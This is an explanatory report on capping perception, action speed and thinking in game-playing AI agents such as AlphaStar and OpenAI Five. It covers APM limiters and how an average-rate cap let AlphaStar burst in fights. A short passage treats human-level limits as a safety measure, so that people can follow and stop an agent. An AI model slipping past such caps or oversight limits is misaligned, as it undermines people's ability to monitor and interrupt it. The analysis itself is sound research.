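# Perception, action and thinking as separate targets when AI agents are held to human limits

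## The three channels and the purposes of a human limit

An artificial agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its situation and choosing an action. Designers sometimes hold an agent to human limits, meaning they keep some of its abilities at or below a person's level. They have done this mostly with agents that play games, because a computer can beat people at many games in ways that teach people little, such as clicking hundreds of times a second.

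Anyone who holds an agent to human limits has to specify which limits. People see sharply over only a small area, attend to a few things at a time, move their hands slowly and imprecisely, and plan a short way ahead. An agent can match a person on any one of these and still far exceed that person on the rest.

### Observation, decision, action

Researchers usually describe an agent as a loop. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, do so for AlphaStar, which the company DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, in this case a list of the units it can see and their properties. It responds with an action $a_t$, which specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look again. Between the two comes the policy $\pi$, a rule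 that gives every available action a probability, based on everything the agent has observed and done so far:

$$\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = P[a_t \mid s_t], \qquad s_t = (o_1, \dots, o_t, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

(AlphaStar's policy can also receive a summary of a human strategy, which doesn't matter here.) The game advances, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats thousands of times in a match.

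An agent can exceed a person through three channels, one for each point on this loop. The perceptual channel is how much of the situation the agent takes in through $o_t$, in what detail and how soon. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post that announced the agent, the version that first played professionals could read the attributes of every visible unit on the map at once. A human player has to move a camera and sees one screenful at a time.

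The motor channel covers which actions the agent has and how often and how precisely it can take them. Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), a count of all commands, useful or not. Professionals average hundreds of APM. DeepMind reports that most earlier StarCraft programs controlled each unit separately and sustained thousands or even tens of thousands of APM.

The cognitive channel is how the agent decides: what it remembers, how much it computes, and how many steps ahead it looks before choosing (its planning depth). Board games isolate this channel almost completely. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts how IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by using specialised hardware to search through possible continuations on a scale no person could approach. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion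 Lee Sedol 4–1 even though, as the paper also points out, it needed a human assistant to enter the position and play its moves on the board.

The three channels overlap somewhat. Moving the camera in StarCraft is an action, but its purpose is to change the next observation. Reaction time, the delay between an event becoming visible and the first action that responds to it, depends on perception, thinking and action.

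A cap is a fixed upper limit on one measurable property of an agent, such as actions per second. An agent has parity with a given person on a given measure if its capacity on that measure is no greater than the person's. An agent has interface parity if the designer equalises perception and action but not thinking.

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed something close to this when he challenged T1, the world champions at the team game League of Legends, to play Grok 5, a model from his company xAI. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the model would watch a monitor through a camera with 20/20 vision and react and click no faster than a professional. The terms also rule out "superhuman processing speeds", but the article gives no measure for them. A referee could check the eyesight and the clicking. As of April 2026 the match had no date.

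### Where the division comes from

Psychologists made this three-way division long before anyone needed it for game-playing agents. In 1983 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published the Model Human Processor, a deliberately simplified account of the mind meant to let designers of computer systems estimate how long a user would take over a task without running an experiment. The model has a perceptual, a cognitive and a motor processor, each with a cycle time, which is the time it takes to complete one elementary step.

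| Processor | One cycle | Typical time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Turns a stimulus into something the person can see or hear | 100 ms | 50–200 ms |
| Cognitive | Recognises what is in working memory and selects a response | 70 ms | 25–170 ms |
| Motor | Makes one small movement | 70 ms | 30–100 ms |

Suppose a user has to press the space bar as soon as any symbol appears on a screen. That takes one cycle of each processor, so the predicted reaction time is 100 + 70 + 70 = 240 ms, with a range from 105 to 470 ms. This agrees fairly well with measurements. BioNumbers' *Reaction time*, a reference entry that quotes a literature review, gives an average of 220 ms for simple reactions. If the user must judge whether two symbols are the same letter, regardless of case, the model adds two cognitive cycles and predicts 380 ms.

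These are working values and are not exact. *Are We Ready for a Cognitive Engineering?* (Card and Newell, 1981) had put all three cycles at 100 ms, which would make the same simple reaction take 300 ms. For anyone setting a cap, the ranges matter more than the typical values, because a limit of 240 ms would make an agent faster than some people and slower than others.

The model also covers precision. Under Fitts's law, the time to move a hand to a target depends on the ratio of the target's distance $D$ to its size $S$:

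$$T = I \log_2(D/S + 0.5)$$

with $I$ at about 100 ms per bit. A button a quarter of an inch wide and two inches away therefore costs about 310 ms, more than the reaction itself. AlphaStar never paid this cost. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that it issued commands directly, as coordinates and unit identifiers, with no mouse to aim and no wrong key to hit.

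The model's figures are much less useful as limits on thinking. The cognitive processor takes only 70 of the 240 ms in a simple reaction, enough for one step of recognising and responding. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes has time for more than eight thousand such steps, and good players differ from weak ones in what those steps accomplish. A machine that must wait 240 ms before acting can still compute as much as its hardware allows in that time. Even the model's figures for memory depend on the person. People can hold about three "chunks" in working memory unaided, and about seven with help from long-term memory, but a chunk is whatever the person already knows as a unit. One university student learned to repeat back 81 digits, and the researchers who studied him attributed the whole gain to practice and clever recoding.

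Competitive players arrived at much the same division without drawing on psychology. They have separate names for an aimbot, which steers a shooter's crosshair onto the target (a motor aid), a map hack, which reveals what the game should hide (a perceptual aid), and engine assistance, where a chess player secretly consults a program (a cognitive aid). A player can use any one of these without the others. Canaan and colleagues, who sort complaints about human–machine contests into seven dimensions of fairness, note that tournaments have disqualified players for using a mouse that fires off programmed sequences of commands, and that most competitions forbid look-up tables and spare boards for trying out moves.

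They also note that contests between people usually regulate input and output explicitly, with weight divisions for instance, but treat most other differences as skill. Nobody penalises a grandmaster for calculating further than her opponent, but some people call it unfair when a machine does the same.

### What a limit is for

Whether a cap is good depends on why people want it, and they have wanted caps for at least three reasons.

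One purpose of a human limit is to measure intelligence fairly. Vinyals and colleagues observe that StarCraft's makers designed the game around human reaction times and rates of action. Without those constraints it becomes a different game. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent makes better decisions than a person will therefore try to equalise everything else. In January 2019, DeepMind credited AlphaStar's wins to superior decision-making and not to its click rate, reactions or view of the map. Korzekwa looked at the same matches and thought that speed probably won them, so the two disagree about whether the caps made the comparison fair.

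The same question comes up when machines lose. *AI GameStore* (2026) compared AI models with people on 100 games. On most of the games where the models of early 2026 made any progress, they scored 10–30% of the median human score, and they took much longer over each move. Most of the gap was probably cognitive rather than a problem of keeping up, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, where fast coordination hardly matters.

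A second reason is to produce an opponent or partner that people can play with. *CogniPlay* (2025) lists uses such as standing in for a disconnected player, making a game's characters more believable, and finding strategies that people could copy. Limiting an agent to human speed is not enough for this purpose, because an agent that reacts after exactly 250 ms every time is within the human range but does not react the way a person does. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people show jitter, fatigue and uneven reaction times, and that agents without such constraints often learn behaviour that earns high reward but looks "disturbingly artificial".

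*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) places a software layer between agent and game to limit how quickly the agent reacts, how small a change it can perceive and how often it can act. Reaction delays vary within a game, following a bell curve with a long tail of slow responses because human attention wanders. Each agent gets its own average delay from the range expected of real players. The perceptual limit follows Weber's law, under which the smallest change a person can notice is a constant proportion of the stimulus. An agent built as a partner therefore needs to reproduce the full distribution of human behaviour, including lapses, whereas a researcher measuring intelligence may need only an upper limit.

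The remaining reason is safety. The limit is meant to keep an agent's abilities close enough to human ones that people can follow what it is doing, stop it and, if necessary, outplay it. Speed matters because people can't interrupt an action that ends before they see it. Foresight probably matters more, since AlphaGo won even under a very strict motor limit, with a person making its moves on the board. An overseer also has to consider the most an agent could do when people are trying to stop it, rather than its typical performance.

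The best limit may therefore depend on its purpose. Interface parity suits a researcher who wants to measure judgement, because it rules out other explanations for a win. It is less useful to someone worried about control, because it leaves the agent's advantage in thinking, which is what worries them. A designer who wants a pleasant opponent may need some human weakness in all three channels. Most of the controlled evidence comes from games, where researchers can count inputs and outputs exactly, and it applies to safety only by analogy.

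### The games, and how agents learn them

Most of that evidence comes from five games. In StarCraft II, a real-time game made by Blizzard Entertainment, two players each gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the other's base. Each player sees only what their own units can see, and "fog of war" hides the rest. Players call running the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in a fight "micro". AlphaStar had roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step.

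In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. OpenAI's team of agents, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019. Quake III Arena is a first-person shooter, and in its Capture the Flag mode each team tries to carry off the other's flag. DeepMind's agent for this mode was FTW. Super Smash Bros. Melee is a Nintendo fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform, and fractions of a second decide many exchanges. Chess has no hidden information and rewards fast hands only when a player is nearly out of time, so a chess program's advantage is almost entirely in thinking.

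Most of these agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is systematic trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number as its reward (1 for a win and 0 for a loss, say), and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to reward more likely. In self-play, the agent's opponents are copies of itself, which improve as it does. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992, was an early success. DeepMind's *AlphaStar*, a second post from October 2019, uses it to introduce both ideas.

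In self-play, an agent can learn to beat its current self but forget how to beat an older one, like a player who moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. DeepMind addressed this with a "League" that held many past versions, plus special agents trained only to expose the main agents' weaknesses. AlphaStar also started from a policy that imitated human games, because it would almost never have found a workable strategy by chance. A reward for winning is the same whether the agent wins by foresight or by fast clicking, so designers who want only the first kind of win have to build in the limits themselves.

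This report discusses several versions of AlphaStar. By Korzekwa's timeline, it beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018, with TLO playing a race (one of the game's three factions) that was not his usual one. On 19 December, after another week of training, it beat the stronger Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019. That day, MaNa won a live match against a new version that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera as people do. In July, an experimental version began playing anonymously on the European online ladder against people who had opted in. DeepMind presented a revised version on 30 October 2019. It played all three races, used the camera view and had tighter limits on its actions, which DeepMind had set with TLO's help. It reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, and ranked above 99.8% of active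 players.

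## The view that limiting the speed and precision of actions is enough

People who compare game-playing agents with humans agree that the agents can issue commands faster than any human, and exactly on target. Korzekwa argues that people already know computers are faster at whatever they can do, so the interesting question is whether an agent makes better decisions. The most direct way to remove the agent's advantage is to cap the speed and precision of its actions at the human level, or slightly below it, and to limit nothing else.

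The argument for limiting only speed and precision works by elimination. If an agent can't respond sooner, issue commands more often or aim better than its opponent, and it still wins, it must have chosen better commands. (Seeing more of the map could also explain the win, which is why AlphaStar's designers later added a camera.) Human limits are hard to measure, but the designer doesn't need to know exactly where they lie. It is enough to hold the agent to a rate at which people demonstrably win at the highest level. If the cap turns out to be too strict, a win is even more convincing, though a loss proves little.

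On this view, designers deliberately leave strategy uncapped. They limit the speed and precision of actions so that differences in strategy can decide the game, and a cap on planning would remove what they want to measure. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that roughly followed this approach. The team slowed OpenAI Five's reactions to be closer to human speed but didn't make it read the screen as a player does, partly because they wanted to study strategic planning rather than visual processing.

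Another argument for limiting actions is that an agent that can win every fight through perfect control has little reason to discover other strategies. TLO, who advised DeepMind on AlphaStar's limits, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that AlphaStar's style before the limits was "a little bit degenerate", often favouring a single type of unit and ending the game with one perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies very quickly after DeepMind restricted its actions. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said in the same interview that he wanted the agent to be unable to control all its units perfectly, so that it would face choices such as moving some out of danger and coming back to them later.

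TLO was involved in the project, and DeepMind also changed the training method and the agent's view of the map between January and October 2019. His account is therefore weak evidence that the caps alone made the difference, though a controlled experiment in which DeepMind loosened only the action limit supports the same conclusion.

### What human hands can do

To copy human motor limits, a designer needs to know how soon people respond, how accurately they aim and how often they act.

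The usual figure for speed is the simple reaction time, which averages about 220 ms for a person who presses a key when something appears. Berner and colleagues cite a laboratory measurement of 250 ms and add that it is probably too short for a real match of Dota 2. A player in a match has to work out what has happened and choose a response, and even a small judgement adds time, so a delay copied from the simplest laboratory task gives the agent an advantage.

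Accuracy costs time too. Take a unit one centimetre wide on the screen, with the cursor 20 centimetres away. Under Fitts's law, $T = I \log_2(D/S + 0.5)$, with $I$ at 100 ms per bit, the movement takes $100 \times \log_2(20.5) \approx 436$ ms, so a player could make fewer than 140 such clicks in a minute even without stopping to think. Turning the formula round gives the farthest target a hand can reach in a given time:

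$$\frac{D}{S} = 2^{T/I} - 0.5$$

Someone who makes 500 aimed clicks a minute has 120 ms for each. The formula then gives $D/S \approx 1.8$, so each target must be within two of its own widths of the last one. That might be possible in a tight cluster of units but not in a battle spread across the screen.

Professionals record rates well above this because most of their commands don't involve aiming. Korzekwa finds that a very fast player can average well over 300 APM for several minutes and exceed 600 for five seconds at a time. In one ten-second stretch he examines, Serral, then a top player, kept up 600 APM just after two battles, while mostly looking after his base. About a third of his hundred commands repeated an order to turn larvae into soldiers, which a player can do by holding down one key for a few hundred milliseconds. On a suitably modified computer, a held key can repeat more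 than 100 times a second, which would register as 6,000 APM.

Other commands do nothing, such as when players click the same spot several times or flick between groups of units out of habit. Korzekwa, a player of modest skill by his own account, tried this against the game's built-in opponent. He averaged 50 APM in a match he played normally and 130 in one where he added as many pointless commands as he could. He thought the two matches went about equally well, although he hadn't kept up the extra clicking during fights.

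### Four ways to slow an agent down

The simplest motor cap is a fixed delay. The agent's action at time $t$ may depend only on what it observed up to $t - d$, where $d$ might be 250 ms. This prevents instant responses to surprises, but it doesn't limit how often or how precisely the agent acts. An agent could still issue a perfectly aimed command on every frame, a quarter of a second late. It can also learn to predict what will happen during the delay, and researchers have trained agents to play Super Smash Bros. Melee with such a delay.

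Another method is to let the agent act only on every $n$th frame, known as frame skip. OpenAI Five combined frame skip with a processing delay. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, so a program could in principle act every 33 ms. OpenAI's agents observed and acted on every fourth frame, 7.5 times a second. Suppose an enemy appears suddenly. The news reaches the agent with the next bundle of four frames, which takes between one and four frames depending on when in the bundle the enemy appeared. The agent then computes its response while the game runs on for four more frames. The earliest possible response therefore comes

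$$(1 \text{ to } 4) + 4 = 5 \text{ to } 8 \text{ frames}$$

after the event, or 167 to 267 ms. The average is 6.5 frames, about 217 ms, which is very close to the human average for a simple reaction.

OpenAI Five's reaction times matched human ones partly as a side effect of making the system run efficiently. Berner and colleagues skipped frames both to bring reactions closer to human speed and to run games faster, and they added the four-frame processing delay so that the game and the neural network could run at the same time. Unlike a person's delay, this one is the same for easy and hard decisions. OpenAI Five could respond to a complicated attack by several heroes within 267 ms, well under the 380 ms that the Model Human Processor allows for comparing two letters.

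Frame skip does have one virtue that an average rate lacks, because it spaces commands out. An agent that acts once every four frames can never exceed 7.5 actions a second, or 450 a minute, however long it has been idle. (OpenAI also gave its agents a way to choose the exact frame within each group of four on which an action would take effect, which would have allowed finer timing, but the agents never learned to use it.)

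A rate limit over a sliding window is more flexible. The software counts the agent's commands over the last $w$ seconds and blocks any command that would take the count above a maximum $K_w$. Because the window moves continuously, the agent can't get around the limit by issuing one burst just before a boundary and another just after it. It can still bunch its commands within the window. Under a limit of 50 commands in five seconds, for example, it can issue all 50 in the first second and then wait. Designers often combine a short window to limit bursts with longer ones to limit the overall pace.

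None of these three caps affects aim. To limit precision, a designer can add a random error to each location the agent chooses. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a quarter of the target's width, about one click in twenty will miss to the left or right. For a target half as wide, about one in three will. Using the same spread of errors for every click is crude, because it makes slow clicks as inaccurate as fast ones, while people can slow down to aim better. A closer imitation of human aim would make the errors larger when the agent moves a long way in a short time, as Fitts's law suggests.

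### How an average misled people about the December 2018 matches

DeepMind's agents already had a rate limit when they beat TLO and MaNa. Using figures taken from human play, DeepMind capped the agents at 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over fifteen, 320 over thirty and 300 over sixty. When it announced the results in January 2019, it published a graph showing that AlphaStar had averaged 277 APM across the matches, MaNa 390 and TLO 678. DeepMind gave AlphaStar's lower speed as one reason to credit the wins to the agent's decisions.

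Five days later it added a note explaining that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys and certain key bindings. It also said that AlphaStar's effective APM, which excludes redundant commands, sometimes exceeded both players' in bursts.

Korzekwa's analysis of the second game against MaNa, which divided the game into five-second intervals, shows why the bursts mattered. MaNa was faster than AlphaStar both on average over the whole game (270 APM against 180) and in each player's fastest five seconds (615 against 495). Korzekwa's average for MaNa is lower than DeepMind's partly because it covers one game and he counted with a different program.

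MaNa reached his peak near the start, when almost nothing was happening. He was switching rapidly between two hotkeys, one for his workers and one for his main building, without giving either new orders. Korzekwa isn't sure why, but suggests that MaNa may have been warming up his fingers or trying to watch two things at once.

AlphaStar peaked near the end, in the fight that probably won it the game. Within a few seconds it moved its army into MaNa's base, keeping its units together and out of vulnerable positions. It concentrated fire on his weakest units first and disabled others by using a special ability to lift them off the ground. Once most of his army was gone, it sent units after his workers. It also gave a few commands at its own base to keep production going.

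An agent can keep a low average and still act very fast in short bursts. If it averages 180 APM over a ten-minute game, it issues 1,800 commands. Fighting at 500 APM for a total of 30 seconds takes only 250 of them, which leaves enough for 163 APM the rest of the time. Its average is a third lower than that of an opponent at 270 APM, even if it is much faster whenever speed matters. Korzekwa writes that AlphaStar seemed to save many of its allowed commands for the critical moment. This needn't have taken elaborate planning, since training rewards only winning, and extra commands in a quiet base do little to win a game.

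So the useful comparison is between AlphaStar's speed in fights and a human's. Nobody had published the human figure, so Korzekwa set out to estimate it. He asked members of a StarCraft forum to name exceptionally fast professionals and found 51 recordings of their tournament matches. He discarded files that were too old to open or that duplicated players, maps or match-ups, which left 15. For each player he recorded the three highest five-second peaks, then watched those moments to see whether the player was mainly fighting. He added two to four more five-second stretches of combat per player and took similar measurements from AlphaStar's five games against MaNa.

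Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM). In combat they mostly peaked between 200 and 350, though a few peaks were much higher. The lowest combat peak found for a winning player was 215. In every win over MaNa, AlphaStar had a burst of nearly 500 APM or more. On 14 occasions it averaged over 400 APM for five seconds of fighting, and on six it averaged over 500 for more than five seconds. It did this with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks.

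The few very high human APM values were the hardest to interpret. In each, the player seemed to be mixing combat commands with something else, such as training new units or clicking repeatedly on the same place, and Korzekwa could not reliably separate the two. He couldn't tell from a recording which commands mattered, though he had expected this to be easy because a recording is just a list of commands. An order to attack a particular unit needs care, while an order to train ten soldiers is important but needs almost no precision, and the fifth click on the same patch of ground may be unimportant and need no precision. His best judgement was that he couldn't confidently credit any human with more than 400 to 450 APM of real combat commands.

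His study has other weaknesses, most of which he lists himself. The choice of players depended on forum members' opinions. He is not an expert at the game, and he decided by eye what counted as combat. His software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, a serious error when the intervals last only five seconds. A more careful study might shift the human range somewhat, but it would take a large shift to close the gap with AlphaStar. The gap is probably even larger than the raw numbers show, because AlphaStar's commands were all exact. He concludes that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have influenced the match substantially and that it probably won through speed, but he does not claim to have proved this.

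### The limiter of 2019

DeepMind tightened the limits before AlphaStar played on the public ladder. It added a monitoring layer between the agent and the game that allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five-second window. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that limits over longer windows also kept the average reasonable, and that the agent's action rate never had spikes that looked statistically too high compared with good players.

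Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 a minute, but this rate isn't directly comparable with a player's APM. DeepMind explains in a footnote to its October post that one AlphaStar action combines a selection of units, an ability and a target, and can count as up to three actions on the game's own counter. The cap could therefore allow as many as 792 APM on that counter. But camera movements also counted toward the agent's limit, although the game's counter ignores them.

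The agent's measured play shows the result more clearly. The paper reports raw APM and effective actions per minute (EPM), which the game calculates by excluding redundant commands. The last column below gives the rate that players exceeded in only one measurement in a thousand.

| Race and player | Average APM | Average EPM | Near-peak EPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran: AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 487 |
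| Terran: humans | 260 | 174 | 671 |
| Protoss: AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 503 |
| Protoss: humans | 234 | 165 | 739 |
| Zerg: AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 655 |
| Zerg: humans | 317 | 205 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar's average rate of commands was lower than that of the human players on the ladder, but its average rate of effective commands was slightly higher because it wasted so few. When it played Terran, about 92% of its commands counted as effective, compared with 67% of the humans'. Its peak rates were clearly lower than theirs by both measures.

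The lower peaks are only partly reassuring. They are figures for whole games, which had been misleading about the December matches because they hid the difference between fighting and the rest of the game. The human peaks also include commands repeated by holding down a key. The highest effective rate recorded for a human Zerg player was 4,166 commands a minute, or about 70 a second, which is too many for anyone to have chosen separately. The game's filter for redundant commands evidently lets such repeats through.

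Better evidence on fights comes from outside DeepMind. Korzekwa looked at recordings players had released of ladder games against opponents they believed to be AlphaStar. He didn't repeat his full analysis, but in the games he saw, the agent's APM peaked at 380, and not during combat. If those opponents really were AlphaStar, the new limit had brought its fighting speed close to the human range. DeepMind had a practical reason to avoid inhuman speed, since it didn't want opponents to notice that they were playing a machine. The cap still allowed ordinary human play, since a version of AlphaStar that had only learned to imitate human games played just as well with it as without it.

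TLO, the professional who approved the limits, said in a statement published with Vinyals and colleagues' paper that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but not superhuman, or at least "not on a level that a human couldn't theoretically achieve". He found it better than people in some respects, worse in others, and very fair overall. He was well placed to judge, having lost 5–0 to the earlier version, but he was also a team member and co-author, so his approval was not independent. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional who advised the project, credited the agent in DeepMind's October post with "the reflexes and speed of the best pros", which is still a considerable advantage against nearly everyone on the ladder.

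AlphaStar's reaction time was less tightly controlled than its action rate. About 110 ms passed between an observation and the resulting action, half a typical human reaction time. The agent also decided in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 ms later, which slowed its responses. It would take at least half that interval, on average, to see an event that happened at a random moment, so the typical response took around 300 ms or more. But the agent could choose shorter intervals when it expected a fight. An average reaction time can therefore hide fast responses in combat, just as an average action rate hid fast bursts in the December matches.

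AlphaStar's precision was only partly limited. To choose a location, it had to pick a point on a 256 by 256 grid covering the whole map. Vinyals estimated that this limited its accuracy to about half the width of a medium-sized unit, and the paper describes it as less accurate than a person within the camera's view but more accurate outside it. When the target was a unit rather than a location, the agent specified the unit directly and could not miss. It could also select any set of its own units in a single step, where a human has to drag a box around them or prepare a group beforehand. The paper reports that the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities in practice, and attributes this to its training on human games.

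### Which number to cap

International Business Times reports that in Elon Musk's proposed League of Legends match, Grok 5 could click no faster than a professional player. In StarCraft, such a limit could mean anything from 215 actions per minute, the rate at which one professional fought and won, to 615, which MaNa reached while tapping between two hotkeys.

An average is the worst choice for a speed cap, because a few seconds of fighting can decide a game, and an agent can act extremely fast in those seconds while keeping its average low. A designer might still supplement a short-window cap with one over a long window, to stop an agent from keeping up a professional's best pace for a whole match.

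A cap on peaks over a few seconds restrains bursts, but it is hard to set at the right level. DeepMind's first limiter had such a cap, and it failed because 600 APM over five seconds was a human figure for all commands, including held keys and nervous tapping. An agent that wastes no commands can issue 50 useful ones in those five seconds. The cap should therefore count only effective commands and be based on human rates during fights. On Korzekwa's numbers, that means somewhere between 200 and 350 APM, and nearer the bottom of that range if a win is to be convincing. The designer then has to convert the figure into the units used for the agent's actions.

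The limit also has to account for precision, because a count of effective commands treats an exact click on a distant unit as equal to a tap on a key. One solution is to make each command take as long as a human hand would need for it. A keypress would take little time, and a click would take as long as Fitts's law predicts from the distance and size of its target. An agent could then tap as quickly as a person but couldn't click on a dozen scattered units in a second. Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five worked like this. Such a limit would make it less important to separate useful commands from repeats, since repeated clicks on one spot would take little time for both the agent and a human player.

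Someone who wants to limit only the hands should prefer this to a flat cap of 200 to 350 APM, because that range reflects more than hand speed. The same professionals reach 550 to 600 APM when they aren't fighting. They slow down in combat partly because they have to aim, and partly because they have to see which units are in danger and decide what to do about each. A flat cap at their combat rate would limit the agent to human speed in making decisions as well as in carrying them out. Many StarCraft players regard quick decisions under pressure as a large part of skill at the game, so in their view such a cap would remove some of the ability the contest is supposed to measure.

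## The view that perception and attention must be limited as well

Professional StarCraft players slow down in a fight partly because they have to find out what is happening in it. They move the camera, look for the unit that is about to die and check on their base. The December 2018 version of AlphaStar saw the whole map, so it did none of this and could use all its permitted commands to change the game, while a person with the same number of commands has to use some of them just to see. An agent that sees everything therefore gets more from the same action rate, and on this view a fair contest needs limits on what the agent takes in as well as on what it does.

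Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, compared the action rates of the Protoss agent and its opponents in ladder games from 2019, by which time AlphaStar had to move a camera too. AlphaStar averaged 182 effective actions a minute and its opponents 154, a lead of 18%. But about half of the opponents' actions were camera movements, compared with a third of AlphaStar's. Excluding camera movements, AlphaStar made 124 actions a minute and its opponents 78, a lead of 58%. The second figure probably exaggerates the difference in effort. People often scroll by pushing the mouse against the edge of the screen, and each nudge counts as an action, while AlphaStar always moved the camera straight to its destination.

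Looking also takes time. DeepMind found that MaNa and TLO switched their attention between places about 30 times a minute, or once every two seconds. Suppose a player watches $k$ places in rotation, for $\tau$ seconds each. When something happens at one of them, the player is looking elsewhere with probability $(k-1)/k$, and in that case takes $(k-1)\tau/2$ seconds on average to come back to it. The average delay before the player sees the event is

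$$\frac{k-1}{k} \times \frac{(k-1)\tau}{2} = \frac{(k-1)^2\,\tau}{2k}$$

A player who checks four places in turn, for two seconds each, takes an average of 2.25 seconds to see a new event, about ten times a simple reaction time. Real players do better because they can use the overview map and the game's alerts to decide where to look. Still, a human reaction time starts only once the event is in the player's view, and an agent with a full view has every event in view as soon as it happens.

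DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar also switched between places about 30 times a minute, and suggested that it had an implicit focus of attention. But an agent that acts in one place at a time while seeing all of them still has the advantage, because it knows where it is needed next and a human player often has to guess.

### Why a fair comparison might need equal eyes

Psychologists have a general argument for giving humans and machines the same limits. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They have the knowledge, but poor control of their hands hides it.

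Removing a constraint can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Firestone concludes that researchers should equalise superficial constraints before comparing competence. He lists "a constant complete map view", calculation speed and response times among the advantages of game-playing machines, and suggests that these may be why experts find some machine strategies so strange.

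One of his examples shows that a limit on eyesight can explain at least part of what looks like a difference in thinking. Image-recognition networks make bizarre mistakes when a picture is altered too slightly for people to notice, and many researchers took this as proof that the networks process images quite differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that still fooled them. The alterations that made these networks mistake a cat for a dog had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the pictures briefly made the same mistake.

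Firestone wrote mainly to stop people from reading too much into the failures of machines, but the argument also applies to the failures of human players. A player who loses a base because the attack happened off screen might have defended it well if they had seen it.

It is hard to decide which constraints are superficial. Firestone counts limited attention and working memory as performance constraints when people stumble over a long sentence, and he lists calculation speed among the advantages of machines. His principle therefore gives no reason to equalise only perception, and someone who wants to leave calculation alone needs a further argument that it belongs to competence.

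Oriol Vinyals supported the same limit for nearly the opposite reason. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that he was very interested in getting the agent to make decisions in real time, such as where to point its camera. On this account, choosing where to look is part of the skill being measured, and an agent with a full view never has to show it. Firestone's reasoning instead treats limited attention as interference with the measurement, but both arguments favour giving the agent a camera.

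Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, doubts that restricting an agent to a camera view is enough. People can't attend to everything on a screen at once, he writes, and they have less control than agents do over the timing and placement of their actions. In one game, AlphaStar clicked on an object at the edge of its view, where a human would have seen only a few pixels of it.

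His remedy is to help the human instead of restricting the machine. In a tool-assisted run, a person plays in slow motion and chooses the inputs for each frame separately. Madan proposes this as the benchmark for older console games because it removes the machine's advantage in precision and timing. It would also give the person time to look at everything. This might suit a researcher who wants to compare strategies, but it doesn't help anyone who wants an agent that people can play with or keep up with in real time.

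### How little people take in

Sharp human vision covers only about two degrees at the centre of gaze, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Farther out, vision gets blurrier and worse at distinguishing colours. On a monitor 53 cm wide and 30 cm high, seen from 60 cm away, two degrees is a circle about 2.1 cm across, or about 1/450 of the screen's area.

People make up for this by moving their eyes three or four times a second, and they see very little during each movement. In the Model Human Processor, each new look takes about 230 ms. At that rate, a player would need well over a minute and a half to see every part of the monitor sharply. Players don't do this, because the blurred vision at the edges is good enough to notice movement and decide where to look next. But they can't read a small health bar without looking almost straight at it.

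Attention is narrower still. In 1988 the psychologists Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm asked people to track several of ten identical objects moving at random, and found that they could follow about four or five. Later experiments found that people could follow about eight objects if they moved slowly, but only one if they moved very fast. AlphaStar's input listed up to 512 objects, with the exact position of each.

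People also miss things in plain view. In 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked viewers to count the passes in a film of a ball game. About half didn't notice an unexpected figure, such as a person in a gorilla suit, walking through the scene. In other experiments, researchers alternated two versions of a photograph with a brief blank screen between them, and viewers often needed many seconds to find a large difference.

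These results come from laboratory tests, mostly of people with no special practice. People who regularly play action games do better on some of the same tasks, so a designer who wants an agent to match a professional player would have to measure professionals.

### Five perceptual caps, from loose to strict

The loosest limit on perception hides only what the game's rules hide from a human player. An agent under this limit can't see through the fog of war, but it sees everything any of its units can see, all at once and in full detail.

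A camera interface goes further by showing details only for the part of the map the agent has chosen to view. The agent then has to use actions to look around and remember what it saw elsewhere. AlphaStar's camera covered 32 by 20 game units, less than a sixth of even a small 64-by-64 map.

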